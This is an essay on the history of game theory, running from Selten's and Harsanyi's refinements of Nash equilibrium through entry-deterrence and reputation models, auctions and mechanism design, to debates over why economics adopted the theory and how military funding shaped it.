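In 1960, applying Nash equilibrium to a real market raised two problems. Some equilibria depended on threats that nobody would carry out, and the theory assumed that all players knew one another's payoffs. Reinhard Selten published a remedy for the first problem in 1965, and John Harsanyi published one for the second in 1967 and 1968.

One small game shows both problems. An entrant is considering opening a shop in a town where an incumbent has the only one. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either accommodate it, in which case each gets 1, or start a price war, in which case each loses 1. The table gives the entrant's payoff first.

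| | Accommodate any entrant | Fight any entrant |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Enter** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

### A threat nobody would carry out

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates it. In another, as in Schelling's example of the disputed territory, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans a price war that never happens. The incumbent need not even be certain to fight. If it would fight with probability f, the entrant expects 1 − 2f from entering, so any f of ½ or more keeps it out.

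But if the entrant did open its shop, the incumbent would do better by accommodating it. Myerson explains why Nash's definition allows such threats. Players maximise the average payoff they calculate before play begins, and a decision they expect never to face does not affect that average. The incumbent never has to decide whether to fight, because its plan to fight keeps the entrant out. Nash's 1951 paper contains an example of this kind of equilibrium.

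Selten's remedy appeared in a German paper about firms whose customers are slow to change suppliers. He required the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point that all the players would recognise on reaching it. If everyone sees every move, as in chess, one can find such equilibria by working backwards from the end. After entry, the incumbent accommodates because a payoff of 1 is better than −1. The entrant foresees this and enters, because 1 is better than 0. This rules out the equilibrium that relied on an empty threat and leaves only one.

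Selten recalled in his Nobel autobiography, quoted by Econlib, that he had not suspected people would cite the paper almost exclusively for this definition. Textbooks now teach it through standard examples. Rasmusen's *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) uses entry deterrence and then nuisance lawsuits. If a plaintiff with a weak case would lose money by going to trial, his threat to do so is empty. But if he has already paid his lawyer in full, a trial costs him little more, and the defendant has a reason to settle.

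### Mistakes and beliefs

Selten soon found that his definition was too weak. Suppose the entrant can open in the north or the south of the town, the incumbent must respond before it learns which, and the payoffs are the same as before. Because the incumbent cannot tell which of two points the game has reached, neither point begins a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium that relies on the empty threat satisfies his definition again.

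Selten therefore proposed a stricter condition in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). He had called his earlier equilibria "perfect", but now thought the name premature and renamed them "subgame perfect". The new definition assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, so every possible move has some small probability. A perfect equilibrium is the limit of equilibria with mistakes as the mistakes become rarer. Economists call this trembling-hand perfection.

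If the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε, an incumbent that plans to accommodate expects a payoff of 2 − ε, and one that plans to fight expects 2 − 3ε. Accommodating is better however small ε is, so the threat to fight fails the new test, even when the incumbent cannot see where the shop is. Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember their own past moves and what they knew has at least one perfect equilibrium.

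He also concluded that the normal form, the table of strategies and payoffs, leaves out important information about what players know when they act. If the incumbent had to order its price cuts before knowing whether the entrant would come, the table would be the same. But there would be no separate decision after entry, so both equilibria would be subgame perfect. Von Neumann had argued that players lose nothing by choosing a complete plan in advance. That is true, but an economist who looks only at the table cannot always tell which plans the players would carry out.

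Trembling-hand perfection is hard to use in complicated games. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) offered a more practical condition. At every decision, even one the players do not expect to reach, the player must have a belief about what has happened so far. These beliefs must be consistent with the strategies, and each choice must be the best one for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. In the game with two sites, fighting loses 1 and accommodating earns 1 at either site, so no belief can justify fighting.

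Suppose one payoff changes, so that the incumbent gets 2 from fighting a shop in the north. If the incumbent believes the shop is there with probability r, it expects 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1 from fighting, which is more than 1 when r is above ⅔. An entrant that expects the incumbent to hold such a belief and fight stays out. Since nobody enters, the belief is never tested. Kreps and Wilson's condition does not exclude this equilibrium, but it requires the modeller to state the belief behind it, so a reader can ask whether that belief is reasonable.

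### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Suppose next that the entrant does not know whether the incumbent is normal, with the payoffs in the table, or tough, meaning that it always fights. The incumbent can build an expensive warehouse to look tough, but whether this is worth doing depends on what the entrant already believes about the incumbent. To interpret the warehouse, the entrant must consider what the incumbent thinks the entrant believes, and so on without end. Oskar Morgenstern had noticed this kind of regress in economic forecasting before the war.

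Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed a regress of beliefs for the lack of progress on these games. If players represent their beliefs as probabilities, each needs probabilities for the others' payoffs, then for the probabilities the others assign, and so on. With ten players, each has 9 beliefs at the first level, 81 at the second, and even more at the third.

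Harsanyi solved the problem by adding a move by chance at the start of the game. Each player's type is drawn from a probability distribution that everybody knows, but each player learns only his own type, which includes his payoffs and what he knows about the others. The players are then like people in a card game who know what is in the pack but cannot see one another's hands, and game theorists already knew how to analyse games of that kind.

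This scheme can represent almost any kind of ignorance. For example, if the entrant does not know whether the incumbent can afford a price war, the modeller can include a type of incumbent that a price war would ruin. That type never fights, which has the same effect as being unable to fight.

If the incumbent is tough with probability p, the entrant expects (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from entering, so it enters only if p is below one half. The distribution also determines what the incumbent thinks the entrant believes. Suppose p is 0.4 and half of all entrants know the incumbent's type, whichever it is. Informed entrants enter only if the incumbent is normal, and uninformed ones always enter because 0.4 is below one half. A tough incumbent therefore expects entry half the time, and a normal one expects it every time. Everyone can work out beliefs at every further level from the same probabilities.

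An equilibrium of the enlarged game gives a strategy for every type of every player. Economists could now represent the well-informed buyer whom Richard Stone had described in 1948 and ask what he would reveal. In 1973 Harsanyi also used types to explain why anyone would play a mixed strategy. A player who mixes is indifferent between the strategies, so he has no reason to keep to the right probabilities. But if each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player knows, almost every type strictly prefers one strategy, and the choice looks random to an opponent who cannot see the type.

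### Twenty towns

Selten then found a game in which he thought sensible people would not follow the strategy his own method implied. Suppose the incumbent has shops in 20 towns and faces a different possible entrant in each, one after another, with everyone watching. Fighting the early ones seems sensible. If price wars in the first three towns deterred the other 17 entrants, the incumbent would earn 34 − 3 = 31. If it accommodated all 20, it would earn only 20.

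Under backward induction, however, all 20 competitors enter and the incumbent never fights. In the last town, the incumbent accommodates the entrant because it has no later entrants to deter. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore wouldn't deter the last entrant, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, published in a journal in 1978), Selten accepted the logic of backward induction but did not expect well-informed players to follow it. He connected the problem to the prisoner's dilemma played a fixed number of times, in which Armen Alchian and John Williams had also ignored backward induction. He thought that explaining how people actually play would require a theory of limited rationality.

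Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed abandoning equilibrium in games like this. Each player would estimate how likely every later choice was, then do what was best for himself given those estimates. An entrant that thought a fight likely after seeing earlier fights would stay out. This gives the intuitive result, but the method needs a source for the estimates and does not require them to match what the other players would want to do.

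### A one-in-a-thousand doubt

Another answer was to keep equilibrium and use Harsanyi's types. Suppose entrants think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is tough. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. A tough incumbent would certainly fight, so each time an entrant comes in and the incumbent fights, the probability that the incumbent is tough at least doubles. After nine fights it is at least 0.512, so nobody else enters.

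A normal incumbent could therefore fight every entrant, lose 1 in at most nine towns, and get 2 in every other town. In 100 towns it would earn at least 173, compared with 100 if it accommodated everyone. Accommodating everyone is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even though the entrants are almost certain that the incumbent is normal.

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) works out the full equilibrium for a version in which keeping out one rival is worth more than a fight costs. With the same one-in-a-thousand doubt, nobody enters while more than ten towns remain, because the entrants know the incumbent would fight to protect its reputation.

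If the probability of a tough incumbent is one in ten, entrants stay out until three towns are left. The next entrant comes in, and a normal incumbent fights with probability ⅓. The total chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4, low enough to make entry worthwhile. If the incumbent fights, the probability that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it accommodates, everyone knows it is normal, and the last two entrants come in.

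The normal incumbent has to randomise at this stage. If it always fought, the next entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a single fight would convince both remaining entrants that it was tough and keep them out, so it would gain by fighting.

Kreps and Wilson also considered an incumbent that meets the same rival repeatedly and doubts whether any price war could keep the rival out. Both firms then have reputations to protect, and each may keep losing money, hoping the other will give in. In the same issue of the journal, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published models of reputation that included more detail about real markets.

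Milgrom pointed out that an incumbent may fight to deter entrants even if every entrant knows that the incumbent's payoffs are normal, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Selten's backward argument works only if the incumbent's payoffs are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The paradox therefore depended heavily on an assumption that few real markets meet and that most people would not have noticed.

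### How much does the modeller decide?

Kreps and Wilson acknowledged an awkward implication of the reputation models. They suspected that if a tiny doubt can change the result completely, a modeller can get almost any result by choosing the right doubt. They wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this", meaning choose the doubt. Their defence was that Rosenthal had to make assumptions about the entrants' behaviour, whereas they made assumptions only about information. That is an advantage if an economist can find out what the firms in a market are unsure about. Without such evidence, the model shows only that a reputation could explain the price wars.

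Harsanyi's common distribution, usually called the common prior, raises a similar worry. Suppose the entrant expects a town to grow and the incumbent expects it to shrink, although both have seen the same census and each knows what the other thinks. People often disagree in this way, but players with a common prior cannot, because they must hold the same beliefs if they have observed the same things. Harsanyi knew that beliefs might not fit a common prior, and he extended his theory to such cases. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) shows that if beliefs do fit a common prior, that prior is essentially unique.

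Myerson gives the best defence of assuming a common prior. He argues that an explanation of economic behaviour is more convincing if differences in belief come from differences in experience, because a modeller who can give each firm any beliefs can explain nearly anything. This is a good reason for economists to start with a common prior, but it is not evidence that people have one.

Critics also complained that there were too many refinements. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, surveys sequential, perfect, proper, persistent and stable equilibria. Some of these follow Selten in requiring sensible behaviour from each point in the game onwards. Others require players to interpret a surprising move as part of a sensible plan whenever they can. Van Damme warns that such requirements can easily conflict, so the search for a universal solution might continue. Blume and Meier (2019),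 in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, were still working on the problem a quarter of a century after he wrote the survey.

The reputation game shows how the refinements multiplied. In one sequential equilibrium with two entrants, the incumbent is tough with probability ⅔, where "tough" now means only that it prefers fighting. The first entrant comes in, and either type of incumbent accommodates it. The second entrant plans to stay out after an accommodation but enter after a fight, because it would take a fight as a sign of weakness and lower its probability of a tough incumbent from ⅔ to ¼. No fight happens in this equilibrium, so the usual rules of probability do not rule out this belief. Kreps and Wilson thought the belief made little sense and excluded it by adding a condition that fighting must never make an incumbent look less tough. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential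 Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) disputed a claim in the original 1982 paper about which beliefs its definition allows.

These disagreements matter less than the number of definitions suggests. For almost all payoffs, a sequential equilibrium leads to the same play as some trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. When everyone sees every move, working backwards is usually enough. The definitions differ most when a player must interpret a move that nobody expected, and economists who study such games often have to defend their assumption about what that player would believe.

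The demands on players' reasoning are harder to defend. In the 20-town game without doubts, an entrant that has watched the incumbent fight five times must still expect it to accommodate the sixth entrant. If fights are mistakes, the entrant must believe that the incumbent made five separate ones. The reputation models explain the fights more naturally, but their players have to update probabilities correctly and randomise in exactly the right proportions.

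Van Damme mentions one reply, that players may reach an equilibrium through learning or natural selection, without calculating it. But learning can leave the original problem unsolved. If potential entrants always stay out, they never see how the incumbent would respond, so they don't learn that their fear of a price war is mistaken.

### Who paid for Harsanyi's and Selten's work

In his 1967 paper, Harsanyi credited a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and a Ford Foundation grant to Berkeley's business school, where he worked. He also had support from the Stanford center for the behavioral sciences, which Ford had helped create. He had presented an early version of the paper at a Princeton conference in April 1965, and he thanked Selten, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler for discussions at a workshop in Jerusalem that autumn. All four also worked under the arms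 control contract, but Harsanyi did not list it among his sources of support.

Less is known about Selten's funding. According to the University of Bonn's *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten*, he held posts at Frankfurt, Berlin, Bielefeld and Bonn, and spent 1967–68 at Berkeley. The Berkeley research centre that administered Harsanyi's grants issued one of Selten's working papers in 1968. It is unclear whether an outside patron paid for his 1965 and 1975 papers or he wrote them as part of his ordinary university work.

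## Why did economics adopt game theory in the 1970s and 1980s?

Economists began to use game theory widely in the late 1970s, and by the early 1990s graduate programmes were teaching it as a basic tool. They wanted to analyse auctions, regulation, bargaining and competition between a few large firms, where people often know different things, and the theory of competitive markets was little help. They adopted game theory to work on these problems, not because it had made a famous prediction.

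### From a specialists' subject to the first-year course

Nash's 1950 note was cited only 63 times between 1966 and 1983, or three to four times a year, according to a count Giocoli quotes. Even Guillermo Owen's widely used game theory textbook mentioned Nash equilibrium on just two of its more than three hundred pages. In *Game Theory in Economics and Beyond* (2016), Larry Samuelson writes that game theorists in the 1960s and 1970s did almost nothing but game theory, and that other economists had little idea what it was.

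Drew Fudenberg and David Levine were graduate students at MIT from 1977 to 1981. They recall in *Whither Game Theory?* (2016) that the only game theory in the required first-year courses was Cournot's model of competing producers. Ten years later, game theory had spread through mainstream research and graduate teaching.

The textbooks changed at about the same time. Most of Jean Tirole's influential 1988 book on industrial economics is applied game theory. David Kreps's *A Course in Microeconomic Theory* (1990) covers standard material for ten chapters, then turns to games and private information. Auctions were a standard topic by 1995, when Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green published their graduate textbook.

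Kosnik (2014), in *What Have Economists Been Doing for the Last 50 Years?*, searched 20,321 articles that seven leading journals published between 1960 and 2010. Among terms for mathematical methods, those connected with game theory rose the most in use, while those for linear programming declined. She counted words, so her figures do not show what share of articles analysed a game. The share of the vocabulary belonging to microeconomics as a whole stayed fairly constant, which suggests that economists changed their methods more than their subjects.

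Nash, Harsanyi and Selten shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics, the first to go to game theorists (Gul 1997, *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*). Economics had adopted game theory before then, since prizes usually come long after a field has accepted the work.

The three tests of a paradigm give slightly different dates. By the early 1980s, economists who used the theory shared a solution concept, Nash equilibrium. Its many refinements did not undo this because, as *An Introduction to Applicable Game Theory* (1997) explains, each stronger concept differs from the weaker one only in the richer games that need it. Textbooks were teaching the theory through model problems by about 1990. Routine use by people who had no part in inventing the theory is harder to date, but the courses and textbooks suggest it was common by the early 1990s. The change therefore took ten to fifteen years and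 ended nearly half a century after the 1944 book.

### Vickrey's auctions

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey worked out how people should bid in auctions. Suppose two buyers want the same painting. Each knows what it is worth to him, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100.

Vickrey proposed that the higher bidder should win but pay the loser's bid. A buyer then does best to bid exactly his value, whatever the other buyer bids. Suppose the painting is worth 60 to him. If he bids 50, he pays no less when he wins, but he misses a gain of 5 when the other buyer bids 55. If he bids 70 and the other buyer bids 65, he wins but pays 5 more than the painting is worth to him.

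In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays his own bid, so a buyer has to bid below his value to gain anything. How far below depends on how the other buyer bids. If the other always bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, and a bid of b beats it with probability b/50. A buyer with value v therefore expects to gain (v − b)b/50, which is largest at b = v/2. Each buyer does best by bidding half his value when the other does the same, so this is an equilibrium.

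The seller earns 33⅓ on average under either rule. Under Vickrey's rule he receives the lower of the two values, which averages 33⅓. In the ordinary auction he receives half the higher value, and the higher value averages 66⅔.

Vickrey had used equilibrium to study private information six years before Harsanyi published a general method for doing so, but few theorists followed him. Myerson thinks Vickrey's paper made leading economists uncomfortable because auctions did not fit the model of a competitive market, and suggests this may be why it appeared in a specialised finance journal. These economists could admire the paper as a clever study of an unusual kind of sale.

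With Harsanyi's method, economists could see that auctions had much in common with other markets. A bidder's type is the value he places on the item, which he knows and the others do not. A seller who does not know what buyers will pay has much the same problem as an insurer who does not know which customers are bad risks, or an employer who cannot tell which applicants are capable. Economists had studied insurance and hiring in separate models in the 1970s, but they could now treat both, along with auctions, as one kind of game and apply results from one to another.

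### The revelation principle

A seller can use an auction, a fixed price, haggling or even a lottery. The revelation principle, which several economists worked out independently in the 1970s, lets him look for the best procedure without analysing every possible one, including those that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the two buyers in the ordinary auction leave their bidding to a mediator. Each tells her privately what the painting is worth to him, and she bids half that amount for him. If a buyer who values the painting at 60 claimed to value it at 50, she would bid 25 for him instead of 30. He could have bid 25 in the original auction but preferred to bid 30, so he has no reason to lie. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the result is the same as before.

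The same argument works for any procedure. The mediator asks people what they know and then plays for each of them the strategy that person would have chosen. An arrangement in which everybody reports honestly can therefore achieve anything that an institution can achieve in equilibrium. Even if nobody ever builds such an arrangement, an economist can look for the best honest one, knowing that no other institution could do better.

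Suppose a seller has an object he does not want, and his only customer values it at either 40 or 100, with equal probability. The seller asks the customer which it is. If the customer says 40, he gets the object with probability x and pays 40x on average, the most he would accept. A customer who values it at 100 could also say 40, and would then gain 100x − 40x = 60x. To keep him honest, the seller must let him gain at least 60x from telling the truth, and so can charge him at most 100 − 60x.

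The seller's average revenue is then ½ × 40x + ½ × (100 − 60x) = 50 − 10x, which is largest when x is 0. He should therefore charge 100 and refuse to sell for less. By the revelation principle, no form of haggling could earn him more than 50 on average. The conditions that keep customers honest and willing to take part are linear inequalities, so larger problems of this kind are often linear programs.

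The example also shows that private information can lead to an inefficient outcome. Half the time the seller keeps an object that is worthless to him and worth 40 to the customer. Leonid Hurwicz, who had warmly reviewed the 1944 book, proved more generally in 1972 that no scheme can guarantee an efficient outcome in a standard exchange economy if people must be free to stay out and honesty must be best for each of them whatever the others do.

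The same reasoning improves Vickrey's auction. Suppose the seller refuses bids below 50. A quarter of the time, both values are below 50 and he sells nothing. Half the time, only one value is above 50 and he gets 50. In the remaining quarter, both values are between 50 and 100 and he gets the lower one, which averages 66⅔. His average revenue rises from 33⅓ to 41⅔, and Myerson proved in 1981 that no procedure could raise it further.

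A year later the auction served as a model problem, in Thomas Kuhn's terms, when David Baron and Myerson applied the method to a government that regulates a monopoly without knowing its costs. A firm with low costs benefits from claiming high ones, so the government has to let it keep some profit to get it to report truthfully, just as the seller has to leave some gain to a customer who values the object highly.

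### Four explanations of the timing

Myerson argues that economists could not use Nash's theory widely until Selten and Harsanyi had repaired it. The history of auction theory supports him, since Vickrey's work remained an isolated curiosity until Harsanyi's method connected it to other problems. But Selten published his remedy in 1965 and Harsanyi his in 1967–68, a decade before the boom. The demand for applications also led to some of the later tools. Fudenberg and Levine say that Kreps and Wilson developed sequential equilibrium to analyse competition over time more effectively.

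Giocoli argues that economists neglected Nash's theory at first because it did not explain how markets reach equilibrium. It still did not explain this in 1980. If this was the main obstacle, economists must have become less interested in the question or found other questions that the theory could answer.

Another explanation is that the theory of general equilibrium, which concerns prices in a whole economy, had reached an impasse. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu showed that even if every consumer is rational, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, so the theory implied very little about how a whole economy would behave. Abu Rizvi argued in 1994 that talented mathematical economists then moved to game theory. The dates fit, and mechanism design, the study of how to choose the rules of an institution, did grow partly out of research on general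 equilibrium. Myerson and Eric Maskin both wrote their doctorates under Kenneth Arrow. But the impasse explains only why theorists were looking for new work, not why economists who studied particular industries also wanted game theory, or why anyone dissatisfied with a theory that allowed too many outcomes would turn to game theory, which has the same fault.

Industrial economists had a more specific need. From the late 1930s to the early 1970s, American economists and courts often judged competition by the number and size of the firms in a market. Economists at Chicago argued that many practices that looked anticompetitive were efficient, and from the 1970s the courts increasingly agreed. John McGee, for example, argued in 1958 that a large firm would rarely sell at a loss to drive out a small one, because the small firm could borrow to survive and the large one could usually do better by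 buying it.

Giocoli (2008), in *Three alternative (?) stories on the late 20th-century rise of game theory*, points out that McGee's argument is correct if everyone in the market knows everything. The reputation models of 1982 showed that a price war can be profitable if rivals are unsure about the incumbent. Game theory gave economists who distrusted the Chicago view a rigorous answer to it. But the courts were not persuaded, and in 1986 the Supreme Court still described predatory pricing schemes as "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". Lawyers' demand for the new models therefore cannot explain much of the boom, although economists' interest in the dispute might.

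Business schools also gave game theorists jobs and colleagues. Robert Wilson had learned decision theory from Howard Raiffa at Harvard Business School and taught at Stanford's business school from 1964. Kreps, Paul Milgrom, Bengt Holmström and Alvin Roth earned doctorates at Stanford in the 1970s, and Giocoli counts them among Wilson's students or colleagues. Myerson, Milgrom, Holmström and John Roberts worked in the managerial economics department of Northwestern's business school in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

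Business schools taught more operations research than economics departments did, so their students were used to expressing uncertainty as probabilities. The players in Harsanyi's theory have to do the same, and he published it in *Management Science* rather than an economics journal. Giocoli suspects that economists learned this approach from business schools, but he says he cannot yet answer the question. We also cannot tell from a list of successful names how many theorists these schools hired, or whether economics departments would have hired them if business schools had not.

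Giocoli compares three of the possible causes: refinements, the reaction against Chicago, and mechanism design. He has favoured each at different times. All three began to matter in the last third of the 1970s, so we cannot use their dates to choose between them, and he concludes that they worked together. He regards Harsanyi as the hero of all three accounts, but he relies heavily here on Myerson, who helped to build the theory whose success he was explaining.

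Mechanism design is probably the best explanation for why so many fields of economics adopted game theory. Antitrust can explain its use in industrial economics, but not in the study of public goods, insurance and the internal organisation of firms. Economists in any of these fields who wanted to study private information had to learn Harsanyi's kind of game. In this sense Myerson is right that the tools mattered, but they spread because economists had found problems for them. *Games and Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, similarly blamed economists for not giving game theory well-posed problems, although the "folklore of economics" was that game theory had failed them.

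Shaun Hargreaves Heap, a critic of mainstream economics, agrees that there was demand for game theory. He writes in his 2017 essay *Game Theory* that people rarely meet in the competitive markets described in textbooks, so a theory of how they respond to one another filled a large gap.

### Could the models explain anything?

Game theory first became dominant in industrial economics, where it also drew its best-known attack. In *Games Economists Play* (1989), Franklin Fisher criticised the new models because they could explain almost any conduct.

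The two competing firms from earlier show the problem. If they compete once, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose they compete repeatedly, and each makes 3 units and earns 18 unless one cheats, after which both make 4 in every round. A firm that cheats earns 20.25 once and 16 in every later round. If the chance of another round is at least 0.53, cheating does not pay, so making 3 each is an equilibrium.

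Making any amount between 3 and 4 each is then also an equilibrium, for the same reason, so the price could be anything from 4 to 6. An economist who observes a price of 5 can build a model that fits it, but could have built one just as easily for 4.50 or 5.50. Hidden information gives economists even more freedom, as Kreps and Wilson had admitted.

One reply is that the models still show what must be true for a practice to make sense. Before 1982, an economist who suspected predatory pricing had to answer McGee's argument that it was irrational. After that, the economist could ask whether rivals had been unsure of the incumbent's costs and whether the incumbent could expect more rivals to enter. Both questions are empirical, although it can be very hard to establish what a firm's managers believed ten years ago.

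Fudenberg and Levine claim more boldly that game theory succeeded in economics because it "works empirically in many important circumstances". They point to a 1995 study of the car market by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes, which about 4,000 papers had cited by 2016. This is good evidence that economists can do useful applied work with the theory. But such studies usually assume that prices are in equilibrium in order to estimate costs that firms keep secret, so they don't independently test that assumption. The car study also came too late to have led economists to adopt game theory in the 1970s and 1980s. Fudenberg and Levine concede that the theory can give too wide a range of predictions when a situation is complex or unfamiliar.

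Fisher's criticism is much weaker for auctions. The rules of an auction are written down, so economists do not have to guess who moves first or what each bidder can see. They still have to make assumptions about what the bidders know and believe, but they have far fewer assumptions to change when a model fails.

### What economists got instead of a decisive prediction

Economists adopted game theory without the surprising prediction that a physicist might expect to come first. The laboratory evidence on equilibrium was mixed, and the theory's best-known practical success, the American government's auctions of radio spectrum from 1994, came after economists had adopted it. Myerson thinks the theory's main value is that scholars can apply an insight from one problem to another, and that it would be a mistake to judge it mainly by the auctions, even though they raised billions of dollars.

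Before game theory, price theory was economists' only general method. It worked well for markets in which people trade clearly defined property, but it explained little about how a firm organises itself, how people bargain when they know different things, or what goes wrong in an economy run by commands instead of prices. With game theory, economists could describe all of these by asking the same three questions: who makes the decisions, what they know, and what each of them gains.

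The answers are useful even if people are not perfectly rational. If a regulator finds that a proposed rule would reward firms for exaggerating their costs, she can see that the rule is flawed without knowing whether every firm would exaggerate, or by how much. Myerson defends the assumption of rationality on these grounds. A rule that fails even when everyone understands it needs reform, while one that fails only because people make mistakes might just need better explanation.

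This defence works better for designing rules than for explaining what firms have already done. A designer can change a rule that gives people a bad incentive, but an economist who wants to explain a price still has to find out which of many equilibria the firms were playing. In 2016, Samuelson listed multiple equilibria among game theory's main challenges. He thought the early excitement had by then given way to "an easy familiarity".

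## Did military patronage shape what game theory became?

Historians agree that the American military paid for much of the early work on game theory, but they disagree about how the money affected the field, and they often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that military funding determined how much game theory people did, and the second is that it determined which problems they studied. The third and strongest is that it shaped the concepts themselves, so that an economist who uses them today takes on a Cold War picture of how people think.

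These claims need different evidence. For example, a contract can show that the Air Force paid for a theorem, but not that the theorem would have been different if a university had paid for it.

### Mirowski and Amadae

The historian of economics Philip Mirowski argued in a 1991 paper, "When Games Grow Deadly Serious", that game theory owed its survival after 1944 to the armed forces, not to economists. In his 2002 book *Machine Dreams*, he extended the argument to postwar economics as a whole, which he linked to military research on computers. At the start of one chapter, "The Military, the Scientists, and the Revised Rules of the Game", he complains that economists look for self-interest behind every noble sentiment except their own.

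Mirowski draws on Oskar Morgenstern's diary, which records von Neumann's dismissive remarks about Paul Samuelson, a leading economist, three years after the book came out. RAND, by contrast, was so keen on von Neumann that it offered to pay him for the ideas he had while shaving, an offer discussed in the essay *Thoughts While Shaving*. The offer is good evidence that RAND valued him, but it also suggests that RAND did not much mind what he thought about.

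S. M. Amadae's *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) follows ideas from RAND into economics and political science. Her best example is Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice. Olaf Helmer of RAND was troubled that game theory gives each player a utility function, while the players in a nuclear conflict are countries. He asked Arrow whether a country could have a utility function.

Suppose a country has three citizens and three possible policies. The first citizen ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle and no utility function can represent them. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining citizens' rankings into a consistent ranking satisfies a few modest conditions unless it lets one citizen dictate the result. RAND had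 supplied the question, but Arrow's answer was discouraging for anyone who wanted to treat countries as players.

Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2016) examines the influence of game theory, especially the prisoner's dilemma, on nuclear strategy and on modern ideas about markets and government. In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018), she argues that game theory replaced an older idea of reason, which involved judgement and understanding, with rule-following that a machine could do. A strategy is a complete set of instructions, so whoever carries it out need not understand it. Military planners wanted such instructions because a nuclear war might kill the people meant to give the orders. She concludes that game theory is best suited to antagonistic encounters, and that social scientists who use it for everything else seldom consider where it came from.

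### How much game theory there was

Game theory had no patron before the war, and only a handful of mathematicians published on it between von Neumann's 1928 paper and the 1944 book. By 1953, after seven years of military funding, there was a bibliography of several hundred titles. In 1949 a Pentagon analyst told the writer John McDonald that the patrons hoped game theory would work, "just as we hoped in 1942 that the atomic bomb would work".

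Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because the book attracted people to the subject and American universities were expanding. But most of the people who worked on games in those years depended on RAND or the Navy for at least part of their income, and economics departments were not offering to replace it. Paul Erickson is sceptical of simple stories about patronage, but the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where he did some of his research, reports that even he accepts that military funding was significant early on.

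Amadae makes a stronger claim that is much harder to establish, that economists would probably never have accepted game theory without military sponsorship. The funding trained people and kept them in touch, and some of them, such as Robert Aumann, influenced the economists of the 1970s. But John Harsanyi, whose method mattered most to those economists, first became interested in games by reading Nash's papers in Australia and later did his main work with civilian grants.

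The timing also fits her argument poorly. The military's enthusiasm was greatest around 1950, when economists were ignoring Nash equilibrium, and had faded long before they adopted it. Giocoli's explanation of their neglect, that Nash's published papers did not show how markets reach equilibrium, does not involve the military. Patronage could still have had a delayed effect, since a field has to survive before anyone can adopt it, but a theory that allows for a thirty-year delay is difficult to test.

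Amadae also notes that the Pentagon set up a Studies Analysis and Gaming Agency even though RAND had grown disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s. This is weak evidence that the military still wanted the theory, because the agency ran simulations of conflicts, and people can act out a crisis without using game theory.

### Which problems people studied

The evidence that military patronage shaped game theory is strong, at least for RAND. Nobody would have written so many papers on duels between aircraft without Air Force money. A more lasting example is the theory of repeated games with hidden information, which Aumann and Michael Maschler developed for the arms control agency after thinking about the Geneva talks. Economists still use it.

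Soviet mathematicians had a similar patron and worked on some similar problems. Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of pursuit games at RAND, and Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow later studied the same kind of problem. A standard example was one aircraft chasing another. This is roughly what one would expect if air forces influence which problems mathematicians study, whatever the country's politics.

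A patron can also influence research by deciding who may take part. Herbert Simon recalled that by 1948 any graduate of the University of Chicago, which had a reputation for tolerating campus radicals, could expect a full investigation before getting a security clearance. *A Tale of Two Rationalities* (Foka-Kavalieraki, 2025) cites this as one reason Chicago's economists had so little to do with military research on decisions.

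She also describes the clearest case of RAND blocking work. In 1963 the Chicago economist Ronald Coase wrote a report for RAND proposing that the government auction radio frequencies instead of assigning them. RAND thought the report would harm its interests and suppressed it for about three decades. By the time it came out, the government had begun holding such auctions or was about to, and game theorists were helping to design what became their field's best-known practical success.

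Still, the Coase affair involved a policy recommendation that might have embarrassed RAND. Officers and managers had no similar reason to care which solution concept a mathematician used. Vahrenkamp thinks the main influence was the mathematicians. In his account, they both did the research and ran the armed services' mathematics offices, and they chose problems that suited new methods, with little interest in data. He compares them to earlier movements of experts, such as the American efficiency movement of about 1910. If he is right, military money mattered largely because it let mathematicians work on the problems they preferred.

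Erickson's account of Nash supports this. Weintraub reports Erickson's finding that Nash's plan to turn cooperative games into noncooperative ones was a "problematic fit" with the study of military worth and logistics. Questions of power, trust and knowledge kept coming up in military games with several players. Nash's method moved these questions into a negotiation stage before the main game, which made the result less interesting to planners.

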